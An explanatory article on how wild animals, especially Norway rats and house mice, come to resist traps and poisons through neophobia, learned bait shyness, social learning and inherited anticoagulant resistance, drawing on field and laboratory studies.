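# How animals learn and evolve countermeasures to human trapping and poisoning

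## How animals come to resist traps and poisons

People control rats, possums, coyotes and other wild animals mainly with traps or poisoned food, called bait. Bait is the usual choice over large areas because it is cheap and cuts numbers quickly, but it tends to become less effective the longer people use it. Allsop, Dundas and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced efficacy of baiting programs for invasive species*, call this decline "bait-resistance". They say that for poisoning to succeed, the animal has to find the bait, accept it as food, and swallow enough poison to die, given its size and its body's ability to break the poison down. If any step fails, the animal survives. Trapping depends on a similar series of steps, the last of which is the animal putting its head or foot where the trap can catch it.

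An animal may leave a bait untouched for any of four reasons, and the bait looks the same in each case. The animal may have been wary from birth, fallen ill after eating something similar, learned wariness from its mother or group, or descended from the few animals that survived earlier poisoning. These four routes to resistance differ in which animals are harmed as the defence develops, how fast it appears, and whether it outlasts the individual.

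### The four routes

Neophobia is the avoidance of unfamiliar objects, foods or places, even without any bad experience of them. Researchers usually measure it by putting a strange object beside food and timing how long the animal takes to eat. It protects an animal the first time it meets a trap. In New Zealand, about 20 per cent of brushtail possums that had never met bait refused even harmless bait, according to Allsop and colleagues. Neophobia also has drawbacks throughout an animal's life, whether or not it meets a trap. *Neophobia across social contexts in juvenile herring gulls* lists among them missing new foods and failing to learn about the surroundings. Because temperament is partly heritable, wary animals can pass their caution to their offspring.

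An animal born with little caution can still learn it if it lives long enough. In conditioned taste aversion, an animal refuses a food because illness followed its taste. The form that matters to pest controllers is bait shyness, in which an animal that has fallen ill from a bait and recovered will not eat that bait again. One dose can be enough. In experiments with foxes, food treated with a sickening or bitter additive produced aversions that lasted more than five months. An animal that learns this way has a fair chance of dying in the process, and its knowledge is lost when it dies unless others copy it. Animals with small brains can also learn to avoid harmful food. Leaf-cutter ants, which grow fungus for food on cut leaves, quickly learn to avoid leaves carrying a fungicide that harms their gardens, according to *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*.

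Social learning means learning from the behaviour, calls or odour of others, without the risk of first-hand experience. Habits can spread quickly this way. *Social learning in a nocturnal marsupial* cites cockatoos that learned to open household waste bins, a habit that spread from three suburbs to 44. Wariness may spread more easily than boldness. Allsop and colleagues describe an experiment in which bold animals grew more cautious after watching shy ones, but shy animals did not change after watching bold ones. A socially learned defence can persist after every animal that learned it first-hand has died, as long as young animals keep copying older ones.

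Natural selection can produce resistance without any learning. Animals with an inherited difference that helps them survive a campaign pass it on to their offspring. The defence takes generations to become common, but after that new animals are born with it. The resistance can be physiological or behavioural. Physiological resistance is an inherited ability to survive a dose that kills ordinary members of the species, as with the gene that protects some rats and mice from blood-thinning poisons. Behavioural resistance is an inherited tendency to avoid the bait or device. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* likewise limits the term to genetic changes in behaviour that reduce exposure. The pest control trade uses the term more loosely. In a discussion that the British trade body BPCA published, the speakers also counted learned avoidance and trap shyness as behavioural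 resistance. Trap shyness, the avoidance of a trap, can come from temperament, experience or watching others.

### Telling the routes apart

A falling catch is compatible with all of these routes, so identifying the cause requires other evidence. The most careful attempt to separate them concerns harpoons, not traps or poisons. In *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, Whitehead, Smith and Rendell used the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whalers in the North Pacific, covering 77,749 days at sea and 2,405 days with sightings of sperm whales. The number of whales harpooned per sighting day fell by 58 per cent within about 2.4 years of the first sighting in a region, then levelled off.

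Greater skill among the first crews does not seem to explain the decline, because in other oceans they processed about as many whales per sighting day as the crews who followed them (0.80 against 0.77). Selection without learning, in which whalers killed the easy whales first, also fits poorly. That model came near the observed curve only if 2.2 per cent of whales were certain victims when first sighted and all the others were nearly safe, and even then the modelled decline was too slow.

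The remaining explanation was learning. Whitehead and colleagues used population estimates to calculate the chance that whalers would sight a given group on a given day, s = 0.000313. If whales learned only from their own encounters, the share with experience after T years would be 1 − e^(−365sT), or about 24 per cent after 2.4 years, which is too few to account for the drop. But sperm whales travel in groups made up on average of two family units, which stay together for a week or two. If a whole group behaved like experienced whales whenever either unit had met whalers before, the exponent roughly doubles, and about 43 per cent of groups would have had an experienced unit by then. This model fitted the records best, accounting for 40 per cent of the variation, compared with 28 per cent for each of the two alternatives. This evidence comes from old logbooks, not from direct observation of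 whales copying one another, and the researchers accept that several of the weaker causes combined might also produce a steep fall.

Selection and learning can also act together. In a monitored elk population, hunters shot about half the males and a fifth of the females, while cougars and wolves killed under 5 per cent. Older females were more cautious than younger ones, both because hunters had killed the less careful elk and because the survivors had learned. *Learning from the mistakes of others* found that individual females changed how much they moved and how they used forest and rugged ground as they aged, which selection alone would not explain.

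### Why a near miss is worse than a miss

A sublethal dose of poison makes an animal ill without killing it, so the animal can learn to avoid the bait. Allsop and colleagues report that researchers have identified sublethal poisoning as the primary cause of both learned avoidance and rising tolerance. Tolerance rises because the animals that survive a weak dose are disproportionately those that are large or less sensitive to the poison.

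Animals may get a weak dose of poison for several reasons. Rain washes soluble poison out of the bait, and soil bacteria break it down. Ants and mice eat part of a bait before the intended animal arrives. Workers cut meat baits by hand, so the pieces vary in size. Some animals vomit, although feral pigs usually do so too late to survive. *Poisoning mammalian pests can have unintended consequences for future control* (Hickling, Henderson and Thomas, 1999) also discusses possums that eat bait meant for rabbits. Possums need at least three times the dose that rabbits do, so a campaign against rabbits can teach local possums to refuse bait in the next campaign.

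An animal can learn to avoid a bait only if it falls ill soon enough to connect the illness with the meal, and if the bait is distinctive enough to recognise again. Foxes show symptoms about half an hour after eating the fast-acting poison 1080, and Allsop and colleagues think that may be soon enough for the foxes to make the connection.

A failed capture works in the same way. An animal learns what a trap does if the trap snaps shut on its fur or scratches it at the entrance. In *Too cautious to catch*, Hess (2026) therefore urges trappers in New Zealand to set traps properly and smooth the entrance holes, including by bending back the sharp ends of wire mesh.

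### How fast selection can work

Selection can work quickly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a population resists a poison. Each poisoning campaign kills 90 per cent of the ordinary animals and none of the resistant ones. Between campaigns the population breeds back to its old size, with both kinds breeding equally well.

The odds of resistance, meaning the ratio of resistant animals to ordinary ones, start at 1 to 999. Each campaign leaves every resistant animal alive but only a tenth of the others, so the odds rise tenfold each time, to 10 to 999, then 100 to 999, then 1,000 to 999.

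| Campaign | Resistant share before | Share of all animals killed | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 90.9% |

A pest manager sees the figures in the third column, which barely change over the first two campaigns. The kill falls noticeably only in the third campaign, and by then half the survivors are resistant. Killing fewer animals slows the process considerably. If each campaign killed only half of the ordinary animals, the odds of an animal being resistant would only double each time, and the resistant share would take about ten campaigns to reach 50 per cent. Selection is fastest when killing is very thorough but incomplete.

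Real populations depart from this in several ways, and mating is probably the most important. Animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If a single copy protects (a dominant gene), the figures above hold closely while resistance is rare. If protection takes two copies (a recessive gene), most copies are in animals that have only one and die like any other, and the survivors mostly mate with ordinary partners. With random mating, the first campaign would then raise the resistant share from 0.1 per cent to about 0.16 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. Immigration of ordinary animals also dilutes resistance. So does any drawback of resistance, such as slower breeding or refusing food out of excessive caution, because it lets ordinary animals increase their share between campaigns. Chance matters too in small populations. If 0.1 per cent of animals are resistant, a group of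 200 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none.

Many traits also depend on numerous genes and change gradually. In one laboratory experiment that Allsop and colleagues cite, researchers gave successive generations of rats doses of 1080 strong enough to kill 75 to 90 per cent of ordinary rats. After five generations, the dose needed to kill half the rats had risen 1.8-fold. The rats had quickly evolved some inherited tolerance, but they were still far from immune.

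Field evidence on behaviour mostly covers the first half of the process, in which some kinds of animals are killed and others survive. In a study reported in *Invasive mammal control selects for trap-recalcitrant behaviour and personality*, Johnstone, Garvey and Hickling (2024) used kill traps to remove more than 95 per cent of the possums in a New Zealand forest reserve over 20 weeks. The chance that a possum would be killed when it encountered a trap fell by 59 per cent, and the possums still alive at the end were significantly shyer than those caught before the trapping began. The 20-week experiment could not show whether the survivors' young would also be shyer.

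### Control, eradication and the last few animals

How much a few wary survivors matter depends on whether the goal is eradication or continuing control. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a mid-1990s feasibility study by Bomford and O'Brien, defines eradication as permanently removing every wild population from an area through a campaign with a fixed end date. Continuing control means repeatedly killing a proportion of the population for as long as the pest does damage.

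Control can tolerate survivors, but each round gives them another chance to learn and again selects for animals that resist the method. Control also has to keep up with breeding. Bomford and O'Brien give a yearly increase of 86 per cent for feral pigs after a cull, so holding such a population level takes an annual kill of about 46 per cent. The fourth campaign in the table, with a kill of 45 per cent, would already fall short.

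Eradication requires that no animal able to breed survives. Three conditions are essential: people must remove animals faster than they reproduce at every density, no new animals may arrive, and every breeding animal must be at risk. Inherited trap shyness, neophobia or genetic resistance to the poison violates the last condition, because the method then fails on some of the population, however often people repeat it. *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control* likewise notes that once captures in standard traps level off, further rounds of trapping achieve very little.

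The eradication of goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand shows how much effort it can take to remove the last animals. The campaign took 12 years. Goats that survived each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and because there were fewer of them, they had more food and doubled their birth rate. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days on an island of 2,943 hectares. The hunters succeeded, and people have cleared many other islands of pests, but Bomford and O'Brien knew of no campaign that had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

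People change their methods too, commonly by prebaiting or using delayed-action poisons. Prebaiting means offering harmless bait, or an unset trap, until animals use it freely, and only then adding the poison or setting the trap. This is usually thought to wear down neophobia, but Bytheway, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) found in *A mechanistic understanding of prebaiting to improve interaction with wildlife management devices* that it worked on wild black rats mainly by giving more of them time to come across the device. Delayed-action poisons cause symptoms hours or days after eating, too late for most animals to link them with the food. Symptoms from blood-thinning rodent poisons may take up to five days to show, according to the US National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC).

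Trapping and poisoning both rely on people understanding the animal better than it understands them. A rat doesn't know what poison is, or that someone who puts out harmless grain for several days plans to poison it later. People can also experiment, keep records and pass on what worked. If intelligence alone decided the outcome, people would win quickly, as they did on some islands. Elsewhere the contest has gone on for generations, which is why some people have compared it to humans facing advanced AI. What lets a less intelligent agent resist a more intelligent one?

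## Rats that refuse poisoned bait

The Norway rat, or brown rat, is probably the best-studied animal that avoids poisoning by refusing bait. It may go hungry for days rather than eat from an unfamiliar dish, and if a food makes it ill, it may refuse that food for weeks or months.

Dennis Chitty and Charles Elton of Oxford University's Bureau of Animal Population began the systematic study of these habits in Britain in 1939 by observing how rats fed on poisoned bait, according to *History, Rats, Fleas, and Opossums. II*. The war made it urgent to protect stored food. *Wartime rodent-control in England and Wales* (Sheail, 2007) credits the Bureau with a large part in the technique and organisation of rat control. Chitty and his colleague Shorten also developed a way to estimate rat numbers. They put out more wheat than a colony could eat, weighed what was left each day, and used the daily amount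 eaten, once it had levelled off, as a measure of the population.

### Avoiding the new dish

Wild rats usually avoid a new bait at first. In *Experiments on the food preferences of wild rats*, Barnett and Spencer kept colonies of wild Norway rats in a former stable and fed them from a tray with six compartments. When they put an unfamiliar tray into one room, the colony ate nothing from it for two days, although the tray held almost all the food available.

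Rats seem to be warier of a new food container than of a new food. A chapter on Norway rats in *Ecologically-based Rodent Management* describes experiments by Inglis and colleagues in which putting familiar food in a new bowl cut intake to 5 per cent of its previous level. The effect had weakened after five days but was still present. When given a new food, the rats visited it more often and ate less each time, but their total intake did not fall. *A review of the current knowledge of rodent behaviour* (Clapperton 2006) describes captive rats that ate more poisoned bait from a familiar container than ordinary food from a new one.

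This caution can greatly prolong a poisoning campaign. Inglis and colleagues calculated that a new container doubled the time a rat needed to eat a lethal dose of the poison brodifacoum, from one day to two. For difenacoum, a less potent poison, the time rose from one day to 14.

Some rats are wary of new food as well. One outdoor colony had eaten the same plain grain for two years. When researchers scented the grain with natural oils, the rats were still avoiding it 40 days later, even though it was in their usual feeding boxes. Inglis's result may differ because the animals lived in different surroundings. Neophobia seems to be strongest in places that rarely change, and rats on landfill sites show little of it.

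Once rats start on a new food, they usually eat a little at first and gradually eat more, but this is a poor way to test for poison. Clapperton cites an experiment in which wild rats offered several unfamiliar foods did not sample them in a way that would help identify a toxic one. Some rats do not start gradually at all. One dominant male in the outdoor colony ignored the scented grain for five nights. On the sixth, he spent the first half of the night pursuing a female instead of feeding, then ate almost nothing but the grain.

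Neophobia, the fear of new things, may have developed because rats live alongside people. Norway rats on Breaksea and Hawea, two historically uninhabited New Zealand islands, did not appear to have it. Poisoning may also leave the more fearful rats alive. On a scale from 0 (no neophobia) to 6 (extreme neophobia), Brunton and Macdonald found that 30 survivors of intensive poisoning in Wales scored significantly higher than 30 rats from a protected enclosure. The two groups had grown up in different conditions, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was inherited.

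The enclosure rats came from Hampshire stock, where poisoning was notorious for failing. At least 20 to 50 per cent of rats there survived a campaign with calciferol, a poison to which they had no physiological resistance. Their descendants were less neophobic than the Welsh rats, so inborn fear was an unlikely explanation. The researchers pointed instead to the food supply. Hampshire farms often stored loose grain in their buildings, so rats could ignore the bait and still eat. Welsh farms, where poisoning generally worked, stored less loose grain.

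The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can also weaken this caution. Infected rats were less wary of new things than uninfected rats, and researchers trapped them sooner on farms. About 35 per cent of the rats in one survey of English farms carried the parasite.

### Illness and refusal

A rat that eats a little fast-acting poison bait and survives may then refuse it. Greaves (1966), in *Some laboratory observations on the toxicity and acceptability of norbormide*, studied this in wild rats caged separately. Each rat could choose between plain food and the same food mixed with either zinc phosphide or norbormide, which caused symptoms from 15 minutes after dosing.

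Greaves divided the rats still alive after two nights into discriminators, which ate the plain food and mostly avoided the poisoned food, and refusers, which ate very little of either. Discriminators ate about 59 grams of plain food a day per kilogram of body weight, and refusers ate 11 grams. Rats with no access to poison ate 106 grams.

The concentration of poison seemed to affect what the rats learned to avoid. Six of the seven survivors given 0.5 per cent norbormide in oatmeal were refusers, while six of the seven given 2 per cent were discriminators. Greaves suggested that rats could recognise the taste of the poison at the higher concentration, while those given the weaker bait associated their illness with the oatmeal.

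Rats' refusal of poisoned bait limits what people can achieve by adding more poison. Norbormide killed five of 12 rats at 0.5 per cent, six at 1 per cent and five at 2 per cent. Zinc phosphide did kill more rats at a higher concentration, with two of 12 dying at 1 per cent and seven at 5 per cent.

Some refusers may have been too ill to eat. To check, Greaves later offered them a choice between oatmeal and sausage rusk, a biscuit meal, with no poison in either. Rats that had never been exposed to the poisons all preferred oatmeal. Of the 12 rats that had refused poisoned oatmeal, six now almost completely avoided it. At least those six had learned to refuse oatmeal, and Greaves considered such results consistent with the bait shyness Rzóska described in 1953.

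Learned refusal could also overcome a strong preference. Greaves put norbormide in a mixture of maize, oats, sugar and oil that rats normally much preferred to rusk. Of 44 rats given a choice between this and plain rusk, 27 died. Greaves later offered 11 of the survivors both foods without poison, and rusk made up at least 89 per cent of what seven of them ate. It made up no more than 31 per cent for any rat in the comparison group.

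A rat can develop bait shyness without tasting the poison. In *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat*, researchers gave calciferol to some rats through a tube and to others in their food. The results showed that the rats avoided the food that carried the poison and did not detect the poison itself.

Bait shyness also differs from the loss of appetite that some poisons cause while an animal is still ill. *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3) and the efficacy of brodifacoum* describes Norway rats that readily ate bait with a low concentration of cholecalciferol on the first day, then ate much less within 48 hours.

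### Why rats associate illness with taste

In the hours before it falls ill, a rat may eat, meet other animals, hear noises and visit several places. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, examined why it would associate the illness with food in particular.

Experimenters gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the signals separately, offering the rats sweet water without the light and noise, and unsweetened water with them.

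The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the bright, noisy water, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse. Both groups had experienced all the signals together, so rats seemed to associate taste more readily with illness, and sights and sounds more readily with shocks. This makes sense for a wild animal, because taste is a good guide to whether food will make it sick, while sights and sounds are better guides to dangers such as an approaching predator.

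Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that some reviewers said it used too many treatments while others said it used too few. The team repeated the experiment with food pellets, using pellet size and taste as the two signals. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls. For example, illness might make rats wary of any strong taste, even one they hadn't tasted before falling ill. Later experiments added those controls, and the basic finding held up.

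Garcia's group and others also found that rats could learn to avoid a taste when illness came an hour or more later. In most conditioning experiments, by contrast, animals learn poorly unless the punishment quickly follows the signal.

The aversion weakens as the delay between the taste and the illness grows, and psychologists have proposed two explanations. One is that the memory of the taste fades. The other, called the learned-safety theory, is that rats first treat a new food as possibly dangerous, then gradually learn that it is probably safe if nothing bad happens. Experiments with anaesthesia support the second explanation. Rats that were unconscious during the delay could learn the aversion after longer delays than rats that stayed awake.

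If the learned-safety theory is right, neophobia and taste aversion reinforce each other. A rat that avoids most new foods will seldom have eaten more than one before it falls ill, so it can identify the cause more easily. It is less likely to associate the illness with a food it has eaten safely for a week.

### Whether rats warn each other

There is some evidence that subordinate rats are more willing to try new foods, and in one captive colony the same "pioneer" rat regularly appeared first at feeding time. This behaviour resembles the popular story that rat colonies use tasters, usually low-ranking animals that try a food while the others wait to see what happens. But subordinates also have to fit their meals around those of dominant rats, so they may eat unfamiliar food because they have fewer choices. Their willingness to try it does not show that the others are waiting for a result.

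The psychologist Bennett Galef and colleagues tested what rats learn from one another about food. In a typical experiment, one rat ate a flavoured food and then spent time with a second rat that hadn't eaten it. When the second rat could choose between that food and another, it tended to prefer the one its companion had eaten.

Rats learn what a companion has eaten by smelling its breath. The smell of food influences other rats when it is near the front of a rat's body, but not when it is near the rear. A dead rat has no effect on what others choose to eat.

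In experiments published in 1990, Galef and colleagues found no evidence that rats learn to avoid a food after meeting other rats that have eaten it and show symptoms of poisoning.

Clapperton cites two sets of contrary experiments, by Lavin and colleagues in 1980 and Bond in 1984, in which a healthy rat could learn to avoid a new flavour after contact with a poisoned companion. The healthy rat had already consumed the flavour, so the companion's sickness seems to have taken the place of its own. This is some evidence of social learning about danger, but it does not support the story of the taster, because the rest of the colony would not yet have tasted the food while waiting for one member to try it.

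Most of these experiments used laboratory rats, which have lost much of the neophobia of wild ones. Berdoy tested wild rats by offering two outdoor colonies grain scented with cinnamon and grain scented with peppermint. In one colony, he had put cinnamon oil in a sugary solution near the mouths and on the necks and shoulders of 11 adults. The rats in that colony came to prefer cinnamon, and the preference remained significant for two weeks. The other colony showed no such preference. Both colonies still largely avoided the scented grains for at least 40 days. The scent on the treated rats had affected which new food their colony chose, but had not overcome the colony's wariness of new food.

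Colonies can still pass on avoidance of a bait indirectly, without adults warning the young. Young rats stay close to adults and eat the same foods. They also learn about food from flavours in their mother's milk. If the adults have stopped eating a bait, the young grow up on other foods, and neophobia then makes them reluctant to try the bait.

People have tried to use these social signals to make bait more attractive. Rats' breath contains carbon disulphide, and small amounts of it can attract rats and mice to bait. But only slightly higher concentrations may repel ship rats, and the compound evaporates quickly. *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences* describes using related odour signals to make rodents prefer food containing the poison warfarin.

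### Ship rats and house mice

Ship rats, also called black rats or roof rats, are generally less wary than Norway rats, but the evidence varies. In some studies that Clapperton reviewed, they entered bait stations (the boxes that hold poison) within one or two days. In another, they could take several weeks.

Experiments have also given conflicting results about what makes ship rats hesitate. Cowan found that they avoided a new food basket that had replaced a familiar one, and avoided the familiar basket when he moved it, but not when it contained a new food or smell. Wallace and Barnett (1990), in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus*, found no delay when they replaced one object with another. Their rats hesitated only when an object appeared where there had been none, as a new bait station usually does.

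House mice show little or no neophobia. In *Baiting Technologies*, Meehan describes them as inquisitive feeders that may visit 20 to 30 food sources in a night and take as little as a single grain from one. Their curiosity brings them to bait quickly, but such small meals make it hard to get a lethal dose into every mouse. Between 1980 and the 1990s, only 61 per cent of attempts to eradicate mice in New Zealand succeeded.

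Clapperton recommends leaving bait stations for rats in one place for many nights so the rats can get used to them, but moving stations for mice to encourage exploration. Some mouse populations in Birmingham refused cereals, the usual basis of rodent bait, even without poison. There is evidence that they inherited this aversion.

### Getting rats to eat the poison

Prebaiting was the main solution from the Oxford research. Rats already used to the food are more likely to eat a lethal dose before they start to feel ill. They may also find it harder to associate the illness with the bait, since they have eaten the same food safely before.

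Prebaiting can still leave survivors. In one of Greaves's laboratory tests, 24 rats received an attractive maize and oat mixture for three days, then the same mixture with norbormide for four. Twenty died, and the other four ate almost nothing once the poison was added. Armour and Barnett, in *The action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats*, recommended a second round of prebaiting and poisoning, with a different food and poison, for any bait-shy survivors. They acknowledged that local authorities often could not carry out such an elaborate programme.

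Recent trials suggest a simpler version can help with ship rats. Quinn, Bosarge and Stapp (2025), in *Behaviour and activity of roof rats around bait stations*, monitored stations in southern California gardens with cameras. Over 21 nights, rats entered only 31 per cent of the stations, although the cameras frequently recorded rats nearby. Three station designs produced similar results, and peanut butter and chocolate scents made no significant difference. Scattering harmless bait around the stations increased both the chance that rats would enter and the amount they ate. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to reduced neophobia, although the extra food could also have kept rats near the stations longer.

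Putting poison where rats already feed can be more effective. On an Oxfordshire farm, radio tracking showed that almost all the tagged rats visited the same grain mill. Poison placed there killed an estimated 95 per cent of the population.

When rats have become bait-shy, people can change the food, the poison or both. Armour and Barnett found that a new food could get rats to eat more for a while. At one farm, the rats were eating less poisoned wholemeal each week, but they ate more for two weeks after the researchers switched to sausage rusk. At a refuse tip, seven weeks of baiting reduced the rat population by about 74 per cent, but another 14 weeks with a different food reduced it by only another 9 to 18 per cent.

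Whether rats eat a new bait also depends on how good it is compared with the other food available. Greaves took rats that had survived one test by choosing plain food and tested them again with different plain and poisoned foods. When the poison was in oatmeal and the alternative was rusk, which rats like less, 18 of 25 died. When the poison was in rusk and the alternative was oatmeal, only two of 23 died. Many of the rats that died had avoided the same poison in the earlier test. This is consistent with the failures on Hampshire farms, where rats had plenty of grain.

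Several researchers have looked for ways to overcome bait shyness in ship rats. Adding groundnut oil may mask the flavour of a cereal the rats have learned to avoid. Naheed and Khan (1989) studied ways to eliminate the shyness caused by barium carbonate, an older poison, and distinguished shyness towards the poison from shyness towards the bait. This matters because changing the food will not help if the rats recognise the poison.

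Pest controllers can also use taste aversion. A 1999 article in the trade magazine PCT proposed treating spilled grain with a chemical that makes rodents ill, so that they would stop eating it and eat the bait instead.

The most successful response to bait shyness was to use poisons with delayed symptoms. Armour and Barnett had hoped that dicoumarol, which prevents blood from clotting, would act too slowly to make rats shy of the bait. They tested it on farms, at refuse tips and in a food store, and estimated kills of about 9 to 94 per cent. To their surprise, the rats seemed to become bait-shy anyway. In a laboratory test, 16 wild rats could choose between plain and sweetened flour, and most preferred the sweetened flour. After it had contained dicoumarol for three or four days, six of them came to prefer the plain flour, two immediately and four after a few days.

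Dicoumarol, an anticoagulant, acted slowly, but a single dose had little effect. Rats had to keep eating it, which gave them time to feel ill and stop before they had eaten a lethal dose. They also disliked the taste. Later anticoagulants worked better because rats usually ate a lethal dose before any symptoms appeared. Meehan notes that they also act as their own prebait, since rats can get used to the food while already eating the poison.

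These advantages helped anticoagulants replace many faster poisons. Norbormide seemed promising because it killed rats but not house mice or cats, but taste aversion and poor results in the field limited its use. According to *The Enigma of Norbormide, a Rattus-Selective Toxicant*, it declined in the 1970s as anticoagulants such as warfarin became more popular. Learning from the illness could not save a rat that had eaten enough of these slower poisons, and it survived only if its body could withstand the dose.

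## Rats and mice that survive anticoagulant poisons

Warfarin and other anticoagulants kill a rat by internal bleeding several days after it starts eating the bait. Some rats and mice survive, and most of the well-understood cases result from small inherited changes in one enzyme.

### How anticoagulants kill

Blood clots with the help of proteins called clotting factors. The liver completes four of them in a chemical step that requires vitamin K and changes the vitamin into a form the body can't use. An enzyme called VKORC1 changes it back, so the body can reuse a small supply many times. Anticoagulants block VKORC1. As *Confirmation of warfarin resistance of naturally occurring VKORC1 variants by coexpression* explains, the liver then releases unfinished clotting factors, and the blood clots poorly.

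A poisoned rat or mouse stays well at first because its blood still has working clotting factors. As these wear out, small internal injuries that would normally seal keep bleeding.

*Novel mutations in the VKORC1 gene of wild rats and mice* gives this slow action as the reason people prefer anticoagulants for several species. Reggiani, Rugna and colleagues (2025), in *New polymorphisms of Vkork1 gene related to anticoagulant resistance of rats*, also credit it with preventing bait shyness. Because learning was much less useful, a rat's survival depended more on whether it had inherited resistance to the poison.

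House mice were hard to kill with warfarin even before they evolved resistance. *Anticoagulant rodenticide blood‐clotting dose‐responses and resistance factors for Tyrosine139Cysteine (Y139C)* (Baxter, Buckle and colleagues, 2022) cites early experiments in which animals were fed only poisoned bait. It took 5.8 days to kill 99 per cent of Norway rats and 29.5 days to kill the same share of house mice, even though the mice's bait was five times as strong.

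### From warfarin to stronger poisons

Pest controllers began using warfarin around 1950. Norway rats in Scotland were surviving it by 1958, and the first published report followed in 1960. Resistant house mice appeared in Britain in the early 1960s, and researchers reported resistant rats in the United States in the 1970s.

Breeding experiments with Norway rats traced the resistance to a single dominant gene, according to *Norway rat*, a guide from the pesticide industry's Rodenticide Resistance Action Committee (RRAC). One copy gave some protection. In 2004, two research groups independently identified the gene, which codes for VKORC1. Researchers could then test DNA from a piece of tail for protective variants instead of having to give poison to live animals.

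Manufacturers had already responded to resistance in the 1970s and 1980s by introducing stronger poisons, the second-generation anticoagulants bromadiolone, difenacoum, brodifacoum, flocoumafen and difethialone. These attack the same enzyme as warfarin but have a larger side group, which fills more of the pocket where vitamin K normally binds. In the experiments by Baxter and colleagues, it took 1.5 milligrams of warfarin per kilogram of body weight to disrupt clotting in half of ordinary male mice, but only 0.39 milligrams of brodifacoum.

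### How a small change in the enzyme protects

VKORC1 is a chain of 163 amino acids, and swapping one of them can be enough to protect an animal. Researchers name each variant after the swap. In Y139C, for example, cysteine (C) replaces tyrosine (Y) at position 139.

The tyrosine at that position normally forms a bond that helps hold the poison in place. Cysteine can't form this bond, so the poison binds less tightly, but the enzyme can still recycle vitamin K. In a computer model by Reggiani and colleagues, brodifacoum bound less tightly to the Y139C enzyme. The model also predicted that L128S, another common variant in mice, would make very little difference, yet mice that carry it do resist anticoagulants. A computer model alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a variant protects.

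Tests on live animals give a better measure, the resistance factor. This is the dose a resistant animal needs divided by the dose that has the same effect on an ordinary one. To calculate it for Y139C, Baxter and colleagues used descendants of wild mice caught around Reading in the 1980s. Researchers had bred the protective gene into a laboratory strain over six generations, so the resistant mice were otherwise similar to the ordinary ones. The team dosed each mouse through a tube and, 24 hours later, tested how fast its blood clotted.

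For warfarin, the resistance factor was about 275 in male mice and 533 in females. These figures are rough because even very large doses affected fewer than half of the mice, but warfarin would almost certainly fail. The factors were much lower for the second-generation poisons. The table shows them alongside RRAC's figures for Norway rats with two copies of the variant, with males listed before females for both species.

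| Poison | Mice, one copy of Y139C | Mice, two copies of Y139C | Rats, Y139C | Rats, Y139F | Rats, L120Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromadiolone | 5.6 / 6.5 | 16.6 / 21.0 | 17 / 15 | 7 / 9 | 10 / 14 |
| Difenacoum | 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 2.7 | 1.6 / 2.9 | 1.4 / 1.9 | 4.8 / 12 |
| Brodifacoum | 1.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 6.7 |
| Flocoumafen | 0.9 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
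| Difethialone | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 2.2 / 2.3 |

Specialists usually expect a factor below about three to five to make little difference in practice, and one above ten to cause serious problems. Between those levels, the effect depends on the poison's potency and its concentration in the bait. RRAC knows of no evidence that Norway rats resist brodifacoum in practice, although the factor of 6.7 for female rats with L120Q is high enough to be a concern. That variant comes from Hampshire and Berkshire and now occurs more widely across southern England.

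A poison that only partly works kills animals with no copy of the protective gene variant and many of those with one. Baxter and colleagues argue that if people keep using it, most of the remaining animals will have two copies, which makes the next campaign even harder.

Mice can also carry two variants in the same copy of the gene. Goulois, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus*, sequenced the gene in 266 house mice from 65 places in France. About 73 per cent carried at least one change in the enzyme, and 17 mice in the north had a copy with both A26T and L128S. The team produced the enzyme with both changes in yeast and found resistance factors above ten for difenacoum and brodifacoum and close to ten for difethialone.

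The double variants probably arose in mice that had a different variant on each copy of the gene. When these mice produced eggs or sperm, their chromosomes exchanged pieces, which can put both changes on the same copy. At one site in Brittany, the team found mice with each variant alone and mice with the two combined, as this explanation would predict. The team did not poison live mice with double variants, but earlier yeast results had agreed well with tests on live rats and mice.

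Changes in VKORC1 do not explain every failure. Some rodents break anticoagulants down faster in the liver, and researchers have found mouse infestations that were hard to control even though the mice had no known protective variant.

### What resistance costs

The mutations that protect the enzyme from the poison can also make it work less well. Rats with the Y139C, Y139F or L120Q mutation need more vitamin K in their diet than other rats. According to RRAC, resistance may also promote calcium deposits that harden the arteries.

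Without poison, these disadvantages should make resistance rarer. But rats on farms can often get the extra vitamin K they need from animal feed, which manufacturers frequently enrich with it. A rodent's food naturally contains too little vitamin K to work as an antidote, so an ordinary rat can't rely on it for protection against the poison.

Where people use anticoagulants heavily, resistance seems to help rats more than it harms them. In a French survey published in 2010, 21 per cent of the gene copies in 268 Norway rats from 91 sites carried the resistance mutation Y139F. When Goulois and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 and 2015, over 60 per cent of the copies in 180 rats from 51 sites carried it.

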